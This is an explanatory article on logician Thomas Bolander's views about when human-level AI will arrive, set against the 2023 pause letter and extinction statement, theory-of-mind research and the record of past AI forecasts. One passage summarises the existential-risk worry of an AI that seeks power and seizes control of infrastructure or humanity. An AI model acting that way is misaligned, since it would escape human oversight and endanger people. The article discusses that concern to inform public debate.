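# Thomas Bolander on when human-level AI will arrive and whether AI threatens humanity

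## Who Thomas Bolander is and what the debate is about

Thomas Bolander is a Danish logician and computer scientist, professor of logic and artificial intelligence at the Technical University of Denmark (DTU), and one of the country's best-known public explainers of AI. In his public work he has addressed two questions that audiences tend to treat as one: how soon AI will match humans in every area, and whether it threatens humanity. Both became front-page news in the spring of 2023, when many leading researchers signed two public warnings. Bolander had by then been giving talks on AI for years, and the technology changed a great deal between his earliest remarks and his latest, so when he said something is almost as important as what he said.

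### A logician who works on social machines

According to DTU, Bolander earned an engineering degree there in 1999 and a PhD in logic in 2004, and became professor in 2019. His research lies between logic, mathematics and computer science. Its aim, according to his DTU staff profile, *Thomas Bolander*, is to make computers, smartphones and robots socially intelligent, meaning that they understand how people think and can act suitably around people.

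Bolander helped to create a branch of research called epistemic planning. In ordinary automated planning, a program starts from a description of the world, a goal and a list of possible actions, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. In epistemic planning, the program also accounts for what each person or robot involved knows and believes. For example, if a robot has moved a tool while a colleague was out of the room, a good plan has to include telling the colleague, who still believes the tool is in its old place. Psychologists call the human ability to keep track of such beliefs theory of mind. Epistemic planning grew out of symbolic AI, the tradition that builds systems from explicit rules, logic and search. The language models that caused the alarm of 2023 belong to the other main tradition, subsymbolic AI, in which neural networks learn from data.

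Outside the university he is known mostly as a speaker. In 2019 he published a popular book, *Hvordan ser fremtiden ud med kunstig intelligens* ("What does the future look like with artificial intelligence"). The same year the Danish Society for the Dissemination of Natural Science chose him for the H.C. Ørsted Silver Medal for outstanding research communication. Olesen (2019), in *Et efterår i medaljernes tegn*, announced that the ceremony would be on 16 September and include a lecture by Bolander. Bolander's own list, DTU's *Awards*, includes the medal and two teacher-of-the-year awards from 2006 and 2008.

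DTU, Bolander's employer, counts more than 100 public lectures or debates by him in five years. Its account is favourable, as an employer's is likely to be, but it also describes one of his routines. He plays the audience a piece of Baroque music and a piece by a machine that has learned something about the rules of Baroque music, then asks them to vote on which is real. Many people guess wrong. The discussion afterwards is about what the machine can and cannot do.

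### The commissions

Bolander has also sat on several of the Danish bodies that have discussed how the country should approach AI. The earliest of the main ones was the SIRI Commission, which Ida Auken, a member of parliament, and Thomas Damkjær Petersen, chairman of the engineers' association IDA, set up in 2016. In the introduction to its closing report, SIRI-Kommissionen's *Hvad skal vi med AI?* (2020), they say they were responding to growing public worry, frightening press stories about mass unemployment, and politicians' lack of interest in discussing the benefits and drawbacks together. They recruited from organizations including IBM, Microsoft, Siemens, trade unions and universities, and the commission produced nine reports and six films. Bolander appeared in the film that explains what AI is and wrote the closing report's chapter on research and education.

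Djøf, a trade union for economics, business and legal professionals, set up the TechDK Commission in early 2019. CBS's *Mikkel Flyverbom becomes a member of Djøf’s 'TechDK Kommission'* (2019) says the commission was to discuss how technology was affecting Danish society and its values, and to suggest ways of regulating it. The business leader Stine Bosse chaired the commission, which had 18 members. The vice-chairman, Thomas Høgenhaven, told Nygaard (2019), in *Vi har frihed til at komme med lidt vilde ting*, that TechDK was broader than SIRI, which had concentrated more on AI. TechDK also had no institutional partners, and Høgenhaven thought this left its members freer to follow the better argument. Each member brought four worries to the first meeting. Høgenhaven's included rising inequality and the natural monopolies that form online.

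The third body, an expert group on tech giants, was the closest to government. The Danish government appointed it in June 2022 for two years, and Bolander joined it. In June 2023 the group delivered 13 recommendations on the companies' business models, and the government decided to follow all of them, according to Erhvervsministeriet's *Ekspertgruppens AI-anbefalinger* (2024). On 29 February 2024 the group presented 13 more, on how tech giants develop and use AI.

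These seats help explain why a remark by Bolander gets more attention in Denmark than the same remark from most professors, but they are much weaker evidence of what he thinks about the far future. The SIRI Commission's closing recommendations cover retraining, research funding, citizens' control over their data, explanations for automated decisions, and limits on micro-targeting (messages tailored to very small groups using their data). None of them concerns human extinction. A large commission also has to agree on wording that all its members can accept, so its recommendations can't simply be read as one member's opinions. The chapter Bolander signed is better evidence because he argues in his own name there.

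### Human-level AI, timelines and existential risk

In that chapter Bolander describes AI as the attempt to get machines to simulate aspects of human cognition, such as seeing, learning from experience, thinking abstractly, planning and reasoning logically. *Human-level AI* (in his Danish, "kunstig intelligens på menneskeligt niveau") is AI that matches people across the whole range of intellectual tasks. He also notes there that by 2020 machines were already better than people at classifying certain kinds of medical images. A system that can do only this is still far from human-level AI.

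English-language writers more often say *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, for roughly the same idea. Perrigo (2023), in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, defined AGI for TIME readers as intelligence that *surpasses* human cognitive ability, which is a higher bar than matching it. Two people who agree about the pace of research could therefore name different years because one is forecasting when AI will match humans and the other when it will surpass them.

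A *timeline* is a forecast of when human-level AI will exist. It can be a single year, a range of years, a probability that such AI will exist by some date, or a looser statement such as "not within my lifetime."

*Existential risk* means a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Jascha Bareis, Clemens Ackerl and Reinhard Heil (2026) reviewed the academic literature on existential risk from AI. They describe the central worry as an AI that acts on its own, seeks power, and takes control of critical infrastructure or of humanity as a whole. They say the risk is hard to assess because analysts usually multiply the size of a loss by its probability, and here the loss would be total while the probability is speculative.

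In a passage about automation and employment in his 2020 chapter, Bolander uses the phrase "eksistentiel krise for hele menneskeheden" (an existential crisis for all of humanity). He means a crisis of purpose, in which people might find that their abilities are no longer unique and that they no longer feel useful. Quoted out of context, the phrase would wrongly suggest that he is warning of extinction.

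When human-level AI will arrive and whether it will be dangerous are separate questions. Two engineers might both expect it in 2060, but one thinks people will switch it on and off like any other machine, while the other thinks it will slip out of human control within a year of its arrival. Someone else might expect it in five years and look forward to it. Timing does affect urgency, because a more distant danger leaves more time to prepare. But a speaker who says only that human-level AI is a long way off has not claimed that it is safe.

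### The two warnings of 2023

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the first warning, the pause letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, in March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most powerful AI system available. Its signers asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree to one quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The signers also asked policymakers for a longer list of measures, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic content, and liability for harm that AI causes.

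The Future of Life Institute lists 31,810 signatures. The early names included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) confirms that Bengio, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, also signed. Perrigo reported that the name of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, appeared briefly on the list, and that TIME could not verify every signature.

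Signers had different reasons. The cognitive scientist and author Gary Marcus told Perrigo that he saw serious near-term and long-term risks, and that companies had lost interest in responsibility just when it was most needed. Simeon Campos, who ran the safety start-up SaferAI, argued that nobody can manage the risks of a system when its inventors do not know how it works, what it can do or how to limit its behaviour.

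The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, issued the second warning, the extinction statement, on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. It does not call for a pause, set a deadline or list any measures. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers explained in a preamble that they kept the statement short because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and a short text might open up the discussion.

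The statement's signatories included people who were building such systems. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, along with Bengio, his fellow neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. Leaders from Meta did not sign. The warning soon reached politics. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated it in a speech to the European Parliament that September, as Bareis and colleagues note.

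Critics of both texts mainly objected that talk of runaway AI draws attention, money and regulatory effort away from existing harms. The examples that Bareis and colleagues collect include the monopoly power of large technology companies, society's dependence on their infrastructure, and the use of AI in policing vulnerable groups. Some critics go further and call the idea of AI beyond human control scientifically unfounded, or suspect a political manoeuvre by people with an interest in making the technology look immensely powerful.

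The main objection does not fit the pause letter perfectly. Its signers asked about propaganda and lost jobs before "nonhuman minds", and several of their requests, including watermarks and liability, would help against present harms. The objection fits the central demand better. About a week after the letter was published, the Future of Life Institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that a pause would not affect systems already on the market. If one of those systems was making biased decisions about people in March 2023, six months without a successor to GPT-4 would have left it running as before.

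The extinction statement is more open to the objection, since its one sentence mentions no present harm. The Center for AI Safety did say in its press release that society must address the harm people already feel. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, listed malicious use and misinformation among the immediate risks, and argued that governments could prepare for the distant danger at the same time, just as they should have prepared for a pandemic before COVID-19. That is a reasonable reply, though the signatories signed the sentence, not the press release.

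Bareis and colleagues are not neutral, since they want attention to move from worst cases to how companies and states use AI now. But they have some evidence for their impatience. They kept 81 peer-reviewed papers from 233 search results in two academic databases, and found many bold claims with little support and few authors who considered infrastructure, politics or corporate power. However, much of the argument about existential risk takes place in books and blogs, as they acknowledge, and a review of journal papers does not test the best versions published there.

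### What Bolander has left on record

Bolander does not appear to have commented publicly on either text, so his views have to come from what he has said and written elsewhere. That material is uneven. It includes slides from talks in 2017 and 2019, the 2019 book, the signed chapter of June 2020, a March 2024 interview with DTU, and popular articles, podcasts and videos, many of them for the Danish research site Forskerzonen.

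The slides need the most care because they show the headings Bolander presented but not what he said about them. If a heading is a question, he may have answered yes, no, or with many qualifications. If it names a danger, he may have been endorsing the worry or about to argue against it. The slides are therefore good evidence that he raised a subject on a certain date, but often poor evidence of his position on it. The chapter gives a connected argument in full sentences. The interview also gives his reasoning, though in answer to someone else's questions, and it is the only dated item from after the release of GPT-4.

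## Why he considered human-like intelligence distant

In *Kunstig intelligens*, a September 2017 talk to the Danish Society for the Dissemination of Natural Science, Bolander (2017) asked how long humans would remain the smartest. He replied on his slides with another question, "smartest at what?", and then listed, only as headings, reasons for thinking that human-like intelligence was still far off. Bolander (2019) wrote out most of these reasons in full in *What do we loose when machines take the decisions?*, an article for a management journal.

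### The short circuit

According to Bolander, people before computers thought a task demanded high intelligence if only a few could master it, and only after long training. His examples were composing music, playing chess at a high level, solving complex mathematical problems and knowing a great many facts. He said computers could do two of the four by the 1960s. Bolander first labelled it an "assumption" that if a computer can do something that takes immense intelligence in a person, the computer must be immensely intelligent. He then showed the same sentence again, labelled "kortslutning" (short circuit).

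Bolander illustrates the early optimism with Herbert Simon, a founder of AI and later a Nobel laureate in economics. Simon announced in 1957 that the world now had "machines that think, that learn and that create", and expected that within a visible future they would handle the whole range of problems that people handle. In 1973 the Lighthill report, a review for British research funders, found that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. Funding dried up, and an "AI winter" followed.

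A machine can reach the same result as a person by a different route, so matching human performance doesn't show that it has human-like intelligence. In 2011 Watson, an IBM system, beat the best human players at the quiz show Jeopardy. According to Bolander, Watson understood the questions less well than people do and made up for it with 200 million pages of text, most of which it could go through in a second. *Kunstig intelligens*, a talk he gave in November 2019, describes Watson as worse than people at finding a needle in a haystack but able to search millions of haystacks a second (Bolander, 2019). He borrowed an example from the computer scientist Hector Levesque, the question of whether a crocodile can run a steeplechase. A person pictures the short legs and the high barrier, while Watson could only look for a text that already had the answer.

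This point still holds logically, but it only removes one reason to think that human-level AI is near. To give a reason to think it is far away, Bolander had to show that machines lacked something important and were unlikely to acquire it soon.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain a language for computer-checked proofs, certified the result the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Concluding from this alone that Claude matches people at everything would repeat the short circuit. A formal proof has strict rules and an exact goal, as chess does, and this was the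 similarity that mattered to Bolander. But nobody could find such a proof just by trying possibilities quickly, and in 2017 he had listed abstract thinking and forming concepts among the human strengths. Claude also writes programs and holds conversations, and the short-circuit argument is much weaker against a system that does many different things than against one that does a single thing well.

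### Why Go was easier than Twitter

Bolander observed that the AI of 2017 solved well-defined, narrow problems, and that its success came more from computing power and data than from new algorithms with higher cognitive abilities.

In his 2019 article, Bolander offered the rule of thumb that the better defined a problem is, the easier it is to build AI that solves it. Chess has a few strict rules and an exact goal, and Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion in 1997, could compute 200 million moves a second. Traffic has many more rules, and they are looser. Small talk has hardly any rules that a programmer could write down. Most people, by contrast, find small talk easier than driving through the centre of Rome on a Friday afternoon, and that drive easier than becoming world chess champion. Bolander therefore doubted that intelligence is a single scale on which computers are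 approaching us and will one day pass us.

Bolander presented the idea to his 2017 audience as a riddle, asking which is easier to build at human level, a computer that plays the board game Go or a Twitter bot. He then described two events from early 2016. In March, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Go has far more possible positions than chess. The same month, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to learn from the people it talked to on Twitter. Users sent it racist and abusive messages, it began to post similar ones, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day.

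The rule of thumb explains the difference quite well. A Go program can play against itself millions of times, with the rules determining who won, but no rule determines whether a tweet was funny or whether someone asking the bot to repeat a phrase was setting a trap. Still, Tay is weaker evidence than the Go program, because one badly protected product shows that Microsoft misjudged its users but not much about how hard conversation would be for a better system.

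The observation about computing power and data was also correct, and it continued to hold. OpenAI got from its early language models to ChatGPT largely by training much bigger networks on much more text, though new training methods helped. But he seems to have concluded from this observation that higher cognitive abilities would need some other source, and that was wrong. He expected commercial successes to remain limited to specialised systems for a long time, but ChatGPT arrived five years later.

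Bolander also described people and machines as a duality: people get a lot of information out of little data but can't process much of it, while machines get little information out of a lot of data but can process enormous amounts. He still looks right about the quantities. GPT-2, the OpenAI language model he tried in 2019, was trained on 8 million web pages. Someone reading a page a minute, day and night, would need about 15 years to finish them, and a child learns to speak from far less. GPT-2's successors were trained on far more text and write far better.

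It's less clear how much this inefficiency matters. A company pays for the training once, and afterwards the model can often pick up an unfamiliar task from a short instruction or a few examples. Bolander had attributed this kind of flexibility only to people. The inefficiency probably matters most where data are scarce or expensive to collect, such as when a robot has to learn by handling objects in people's homes.

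### Small talk, pizza and the queen's speech

Once computers could arguably do all four tasks on his list, Bolander asked whether anything was left for people, and added two more tasks: small talk and understanding one another. He considered people far superior at both. As evidence, he played a conversation between two copies of Cleverbot, a prize-winning chatbot. He also quoted hospital staff in the United States on TUG, a robot that announced its arrival in the same way whether the situation was quiet or busy. One staff member, interrupted on the phone, threatened to kick it in the camera. He then showed a film of an 18-month-old boy helping an adult without instructions.

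Two months later, in *De svære problemer i kunstig intelligens*, a talk to DTU alumni, Bolander (2017) said that one reason language is so difficult for AI is that people understand each other's words through shared experiences. He gave the example of asking someone to take the pizza out of the oven and put it on the table, or to take the pizza out of the oven and close it. Anyone who has used an oven knows that "it" is the pizza in the first request and the oven in the second. He also showed his own chat with the bot on the website of SEB, a Swedish bank. He asked how to open an account, and the chat went smoothly until the bot asked whether he had a Swedish electronic ID. When he replied that he was from Denmark, the bot could not interpret this and asked him to rephrase.

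By November 2019, Bolander's slides included a New Year speech for the Danish queen that GPT-2 had generated from her earlier ones. The speech opens in a passable royal tone, then drifts to an ancient sport and a tournament called "Svenskninge", and includes a timetable in which play starts at 20:00 and ends at 19:00.

Bolander attributed GPT-2's limits to its training data, which was only text. He compared the model to a person trying to learn Japanese from transcripts alone. Such a person might form correct sentences and even briefly fool Japanese speakers, but would not know how to convey a particular message. He thought adding pictures or video would most likely take too much data and computing power, at least with the techniques of the time. He found it conceivable that humans would "forever be better natural language users", even if AI developed explosively.

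Little of this still holds. Current language models handle the pizza and oven example without ever having cooked, stay on a subject for many pages, and in many cases take images as well as text. The 2017 talk also explained the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the test with five-minute chats. Judges mistook GPT-4.5 for the person 73% of the time when it was told to play a human character. Five minutes is short, and Bolander had allowed that a system trained only on text might fool people for about that long. But people now work with these systems for hours on tasks that nobody delimited in advance, and if the systems did not really understand language, that ought to show over that many hours.

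### Rules, learning and control

The division between symbolic and subsymbolic AI underlies these contrasts. Someone throwing a snowball can sense from practice where it will land, without calculating its path. Bolander calls this sense an implicit model. Someone planning a dinner party uses an explicit model, reasoning in words about what to do and in what order. Symbolic AI relies on explicit models, and subsymbolic AI, which the article calls connectionist, relies on implicit ones.

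In 2019 Bolander classed Siri as symbolic, which means that if it always misunderstands a certain type of question, Apple's engineers can inspect the code and improve it. But symbolic systems tend to have strictly delimited abilities, and nobody can write a precise definition of "unacceptable nudity". Instagram therefore trained a neural network on pictures that people had labelled acceptable or unacceptable. The network then blocked a photograph of an Easter cake decorated with marzipan balls. Nobody could look up the reason, because the network's model consists of millions of numerical weights. The remedy was to add more labelled pictures "and then hope for the best".

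Bolander saw a trade-off that seemed to him fundamental and unavoidable. The more intelligent, flexible and easily trained people want a system to be, the less they can control it or guarantee its behaviour. He thought we still want to be able to prove that databases and electronic voting systems will do what they should.

This part of the argument has held up best. Today's language models are far more flexible than the Siri of 2019, and engineers can't prove as much about their behaviour as they can about a small rule-based program's. But the trade-off is no reason to expect human-like intelligence to take a long time, because companies can build and sell systems whose behaviour they can't guarantee, and they have done so.

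Bolander hoped that combining the two traditions would give both flexibility and control. In the November 2019 talk he borrowed a scheme from DARPA, the American military research agency, which divides AI into three waves: handcrafted knowledge, statistical learning, and a coming wave of "contextual adaptation". He took the third wave to mean systems that combined symbolic and subsymbolic methods and could learn, reason logically and explain themselves. AlphaGo was already a partial example, since it combined neural networks with a search through possible moves.

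Later work relied mostly on statistical learning on a much larger scale, but symbolic tools remained in use. Alpöge found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the help of a neural network, and mathematicians could trust it so quickly because Lean, an entirely symbolic program, checked every step.

### What Sally believes

In 2019 Bolander wrote that one could have hoped theory of mind would emerge in neural networks once they became large enough, "but this is not what has happened". He concluded that programmers would have to build it in specifically, which he tries to do in his own research.

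Psychologists usually test for theory of mind with a false-belief task. Bolander (2014), in *Seeing is Believing*, used the best-known one, in which a child hears a story about Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the child has to say where Sally believes the marble is. The right answer is the basket, because Sally didn't see the move. Children under four generally answer "in the box".

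Bolander represents the story in dynamic epistemic logic, a logic of how events change beliefs. A situation consists of one or more possible worlds, with arrows for each person. An arrow for Sally from the actual world to another world means Sally thinks the other world may be the real one. Here $t$ means "the marble is in the basket" and $x$ means "the marble is in the box". Just before Anne acts, there is only one world, where $t$ is true, and Sally's and Anne's arrows both loop back to it, so both believe the marble is in the basket, and each believes that the other believes it.

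Actions have the same structure. Anne's move consists of two possible events. In the real event, $t$ becomes false and $x$ becomes true. Anne's arrow loops from the real event back to itself because she knows what she is doing. In the other, nothing happens, and Sally's arrow runs to it from the real event because, as far as she knows, nobody has touched the marble.

To work out what everyone believes afterwards, the program pairs each world $w$ with each event $e$ that can happen in it. Sally has an arrow from one pair to another only if she had an arrow between the worlds and also one between the events:

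$$(w,e) \rightarrow_S (v,f) \quad \text{if and only if} \quad w \rightarrow_S v \ \text{ and } \ e \rightarrow_S f$$

This story results in two worlds. In the actual world, the marble is in the box, but Sally's arrow leads to the other world, where the marble is still in the basket. The program can then derive $\neg t \wedge B_S t$, which means that the marble is not in the basket and Sally believes that it is.

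Bolander noticed that this fails if Sally never leaves the room. The description of Anne's move stays the same, so the program still gives Sally a false belief, even though she watched the marble go into the box. He fixed this by making Sally's arrow depend on whether she is present. Dissing and Bolander (2020), in *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, then put this kind of reasoning into a humanoid robot. *Attention! Dynamic Epistemic Logic Models of (In)attentive Agents* (2023) extends the logic to people who fail to notice things, such as a doctor who doesn't realise that a fire has broken out and whom a robot should warn. In a talk about what a robot would need to help an adult as a small child does, Bolander and Hansen (2020) counted planning and perspective-taking as solved, but working out the adult's goal as only partly solved.

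Language models began to pass false-belief tests although nobody had programmed such a logic into them. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski (2023) gave eleven models 40 tasks. To solve a task, a model had to answer 16 prompts correctly. Most of these were about closely matched stories in which the character is not mistaken, so a model that always answered "in the basket" would fail. The smaller and older models solved no tasks. Two models, from November 2022 and March 2023, each solved 20%, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75%. Bolander's report that theory of mind had not emerged was accurate when he wrote it, but his inference that programmers would have to add it no longer looks right, at least for the skill these tests measure.

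Researchers dispute how robust that skill is. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) surveys the research and finds that most authors reach sceptical conclusions. It cites, for example, the psychologist Tomer Ullman, who showed that models failed after trivial changes to the stories. One such change is to make the container transparent, so that the character can see what is in it and has no false belief. The failure resembles a fault Bolander found in his first formalisation, which gave Sally a false belief whether or not she had seen the move. He could find and change the arrow responsible, which nobody can do with a language model.

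Some of the sceptical evidence is also getting old. Ullman's tests date from 2023, and two of the models the survey mentions, LLaMA2 and GPT-4o, came out in 2023 and 2024. A University of Copenhagen notice for a guest lecture, *Literary Theory of Mind and LLM Fictions*, says that results generally indicate that models such as GPT-5 have theory of mind, but it gives no data. Researchers are also devising tests that go further than the marble test. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) uses Schelling points, the choices people converge on when they can't communicate.

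### From conversation to kitchens

Bolander does not appear to have publicly revisited his 2017 argument to say which parts he would withdraw, but his tone did change. In 2019 he was much more willing to name the technology's limits. In DTU's *Development happens faster than ever but how far have we come* (2024), he described models that "can do a lot of things", thought this was "only the beginning", and said that we don't really know the technology's limitations. He added that few people would have foreseen something like ChatGPT ten years earlier.

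Bolander told DTU that Amazon's warehouse robots work well in a limited area, but that operating among humans is much more complicated because a robot must understand people and conform to their norms. In May 2026, after a humanoid robot had completed a half-marathon in China, he agreed in *Humanoide robotter* (Bolander, 2026) that progress in robotics and AI had really picked up speed. But he found it hard to say whether we were close to a household robot that cooks, vacuums, changes the sheets and fetches milk from the kiosk, partly because it is very difficult to build one that can get around flexibly and robustly in our world.

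This argument is easier to defend than what he wrote about language in 2019, because every home is different and a robot can't learn to make beds from web pages. But it supports a narrower conclusion, since AI could match people at every intellectual task before any robot could change a duvet cover.

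## What he has said about when human-level AI will arrive

In 2017 Bolander said that human-like intelligence was a long way off, a vague forecast that named no year. When DTU asked him in 2024 where AI would be in five or ten years, he made no forecast, calling the question slightly unfair.

### Far ahead, with reservations

He made the forecast twice in 2017. On 15 March, Bolander (2017) ended *Artificial intelligence*, an English talk for Danske Ideer, with a list of expectations headed "with reservations!". One was that a revolution in systems with more human-like intelligence was still far ahead. Earlier in the talk, he had said more strongly that we were "very far" from AI with human flexibility in learning to solve new problems.

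On 20 September Bolander showed nearly the same list in Danish to the Society for the Dissemination of Natural Science. He described human-like intelligence as "stadig langt ude i fremtiden" (still far out in the future). He had dropped the words about reservations from the heading, though he may well have made some aloud. The next item was that AI would "med sikkerhed" (certainly) change daily life at least as much as the computer and the internet had. So he was surer that AI would change daily life than that human-like intelligence was far off. The two claims are compatible, since the internet changed daily life without being intelligent.

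In his 2017 forecast, Bolander said "menneskelignende" (human-like) rather than "på menneskeligt niveau" (at human level). He holds that a machine can reach a human result by an inhuman route, so he could accept that AI had matched people at every task and still deny that it was human-like. On that strict reading, the forecast would be almost impossible to refute. But he gave it at the end of a talk on how long humans would remain the smartest, and most of the audience probably took it as his answer to that question.

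Experts at the time disagreed so much that "far" could have meant almost anything. The title of IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017) fairly describes the range of answers the magazine got from technologists, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who has long named 2029, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier, Dafoe and colleagues, 2018) reports a 2016 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years. Respondents from Asia expected it in 30 years and those from North America in 74. Bolander's forecast was therefore ordinary for a researcher in 2017.

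In the March talk, Bolander also forecast the order in which problems would be solved, which is easier to check. He called chatbots and social intelligence "incredibly difficult" and a driverless car much easier, and he expected companies to start with the best-defined problems. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the cars did come first, but by only two years. ChatGPT then spread across the world while the cars were still adding one city at a time. Anyone who had estimated dates from the difference in difficulty would have expected conversation to take much longer.

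Both 2017 talks also have a slide headed "Exponential growth and the singularity". The singularity is the idea that technological progress, usually driven by AI that improves itself, will become so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. In March the slide came right after the AI winter slide, and by September he had moved it to an appendix. We can't tell from either placement whether he thought the idea plausible.

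### Seven ranges and a chart

On 26 November 2019 Bolander asked an audience at Metalklubben when we would get AI at human level, and this time he used exactly that phrase. He offered seven answers:

- 0–10 years
- 10–20 years
- 20–40 years
- 40–80 years
- 80–160 years
- 160–320 years
- more than 320 years, possibly never

Each range from the third to the sixth is twice as long as the one before. Counting from the talk, the first ran to 2029 and the sixth to 2339. Such a list suits a question where people disagree about the order of magnitude, and it leads listeners to treat both "within ten years" and "never" as reasonable answers.

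His next slide was a chart of past predictions from a study by Armstrong and Sotala, with "lines and grey area added by me". Neither the list nor the caption gives his own prediction. He might have added the markings to point out a pattern in other people's forecasts, so a date read from them shouldn't be attributed to him.

In *Human vs machine intelligence*, Bolander (2019) wrote that he would not attempt any "profound predictions" because most predictions about AI in the past 60 years had turned out wrong, whether laypeople or AI researchers had made them. He cited Armstrong and Sotala for this. He wrote that the machines with human-level abilities hoped for in the 1950s and 1960s had not arrived, "at least not yet". He called artificial general intelligence an important emerging trend whose success was still rather limited.

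Bolander still made some smaller predictions in the paper. He thought it very likely that the coming years would bring significant breakthroughs in making AI explain itself. He expected AI to replace few jobs one-to-one in the foreseeable future. He also thought machines and humans would "probably never be good at exactly the same things", which is the boldest of the three predictions because it has no end date. It doesn't rule out human-level AI, because a machine that was as good as people at everything and far better at arithmetic would still have different strengths.

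### What Armstrong and Sotala counted

Armstrong and Sotala (2015), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, started from 257 predictions about AI made from 1950 to 2012. Of these, 95 gave a date for the arrival of human-level AI or something close to it. To compare them, they reduced each prediction to one year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, or the year to which the predictor assigned a 50% probability. They then compared the year each person made the prediction with the year that person predicted.

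More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. The experts disagreed widely with one another, and their dates as a group were much like those of non-experts. The predictions still open in 2012 also resembled the ones that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala compared the dates with the predictors' life expectancy and found no sign that forecasters expect the breakthrough just in time to enjoy it themselves, as people sometimes joke.

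They had a theoretical reason to expect poor results. Psychologists who study expert judgement find that it becomes reliable when people face similar cases repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right. Chess players and weather forecasters get this kind of feedback. Someone who predicts human-level AI in 20 years gets no feedback for 20 years, and the event can happen only once, so knowing a lot about neural networks isn't enough to make the prediction reliable.

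Bolander's summary is a little stronger than the study supports. Many of the 95 predicted dates lay well after 2012, so nobody could yet say whether they were wrong. Someone who said "in twenty years" in 2008 was predicting 2028, and may turn out to be right even though people had been saying the same thing for decades. The study does support the claim that an expert's date, on its own, is very weak evidence of when human-level AI will arrive.

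If researchers can't tell when human-level AI will come, they also can't tell that it is far away, so the reason Bolander gave in 2019 counts against his 2017 forecast. He could still have defended the forecast by pointing to the particular obstacles he saw, such as machines' poor grasp of language, but then it was only as reliable as his judgement of how long those obstacles would last. A person who has no idea of the date should put some probability on each of the seven ranges, including the first.

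### A slightly unfair question

In the March 2024 interview with DTU, Bolander used ChatGPT as an example to defend his reluctance to make predictions. He said the few people who might have foreseen it might also have predicted many other things that never happened. This is a good point about forecasters' reputations. If enough people make enough predictions, some will be right, and it's easy to remember the correct predictions and forget the others.

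He believed that computers would keep developing significantly as personal assistants able to interact on human terms. He thought AI was developing faster than ever, and that the attention it was getting could bring forward technologies that would otherwise have come much later. In his view AI had by no means reached its limit, "perhaps quite the opposite". He did not say here when AI would match people at everything, but his tone was very different from that of the closing slides of 2017.

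The only numbers in his answer were about household robots. He told DTU in 2024 that it might be only a matter of time before one reached the market, but that it was hard to say whether that would take five, ten or twenty years.

A company announced such a product the following year. Sandoval (2026), in *Humanoid home robots are on the market*, describes Neo, a US$20,000 robot from the Norwegian-American firm 1X that is supposed to fold laundry and load the dishwasher. For tricky tasks, a 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset controls the robot remotely and can see whatever it sees in the house. Five years was therefore more than enough time for someone to sell a household robot, but it is still an open question when one will do the housework by itself. Bolander again found that question hard to answer in the May 2026 article, where he also described how modest the starting point had been.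 He wrote that Pepper, a humanoid robot from 2014 that he has used in his research, can't carry much more than the weight of a table-tennis ball and can't catch one.

Bolander's DTU answer was about household robots, and he chose none of the numbers, so it doesn't show that he expects human-level AI in five to twenty years. A household robot needs hands that can grip a wet plate, a battery that lasts, a price that families can pay and a design that is safe around toddlers. An AI that matched people at every intellectual task could run in a data centre without any of these. The robot could also come first, since one that cooked and cleaned reliably would sell very well even if it couldn't follow a novel or check a tax return. A delay or breakthrough in robotics is therefore only weak evidence about when human-level AI will arrive.

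### How forecasts have fared

Early AI forecasts were mostly too optimistic. In 1950 Alan Turing expected that in about fifty years a computer would play his imitation game well enough that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes. That took closer to 75 years. In the same 1957 address that Bolander likes to quote, Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. A speaker in 2017 who knew this history had good reason to suspect that enthusiasts were again underestimating the difficulty.

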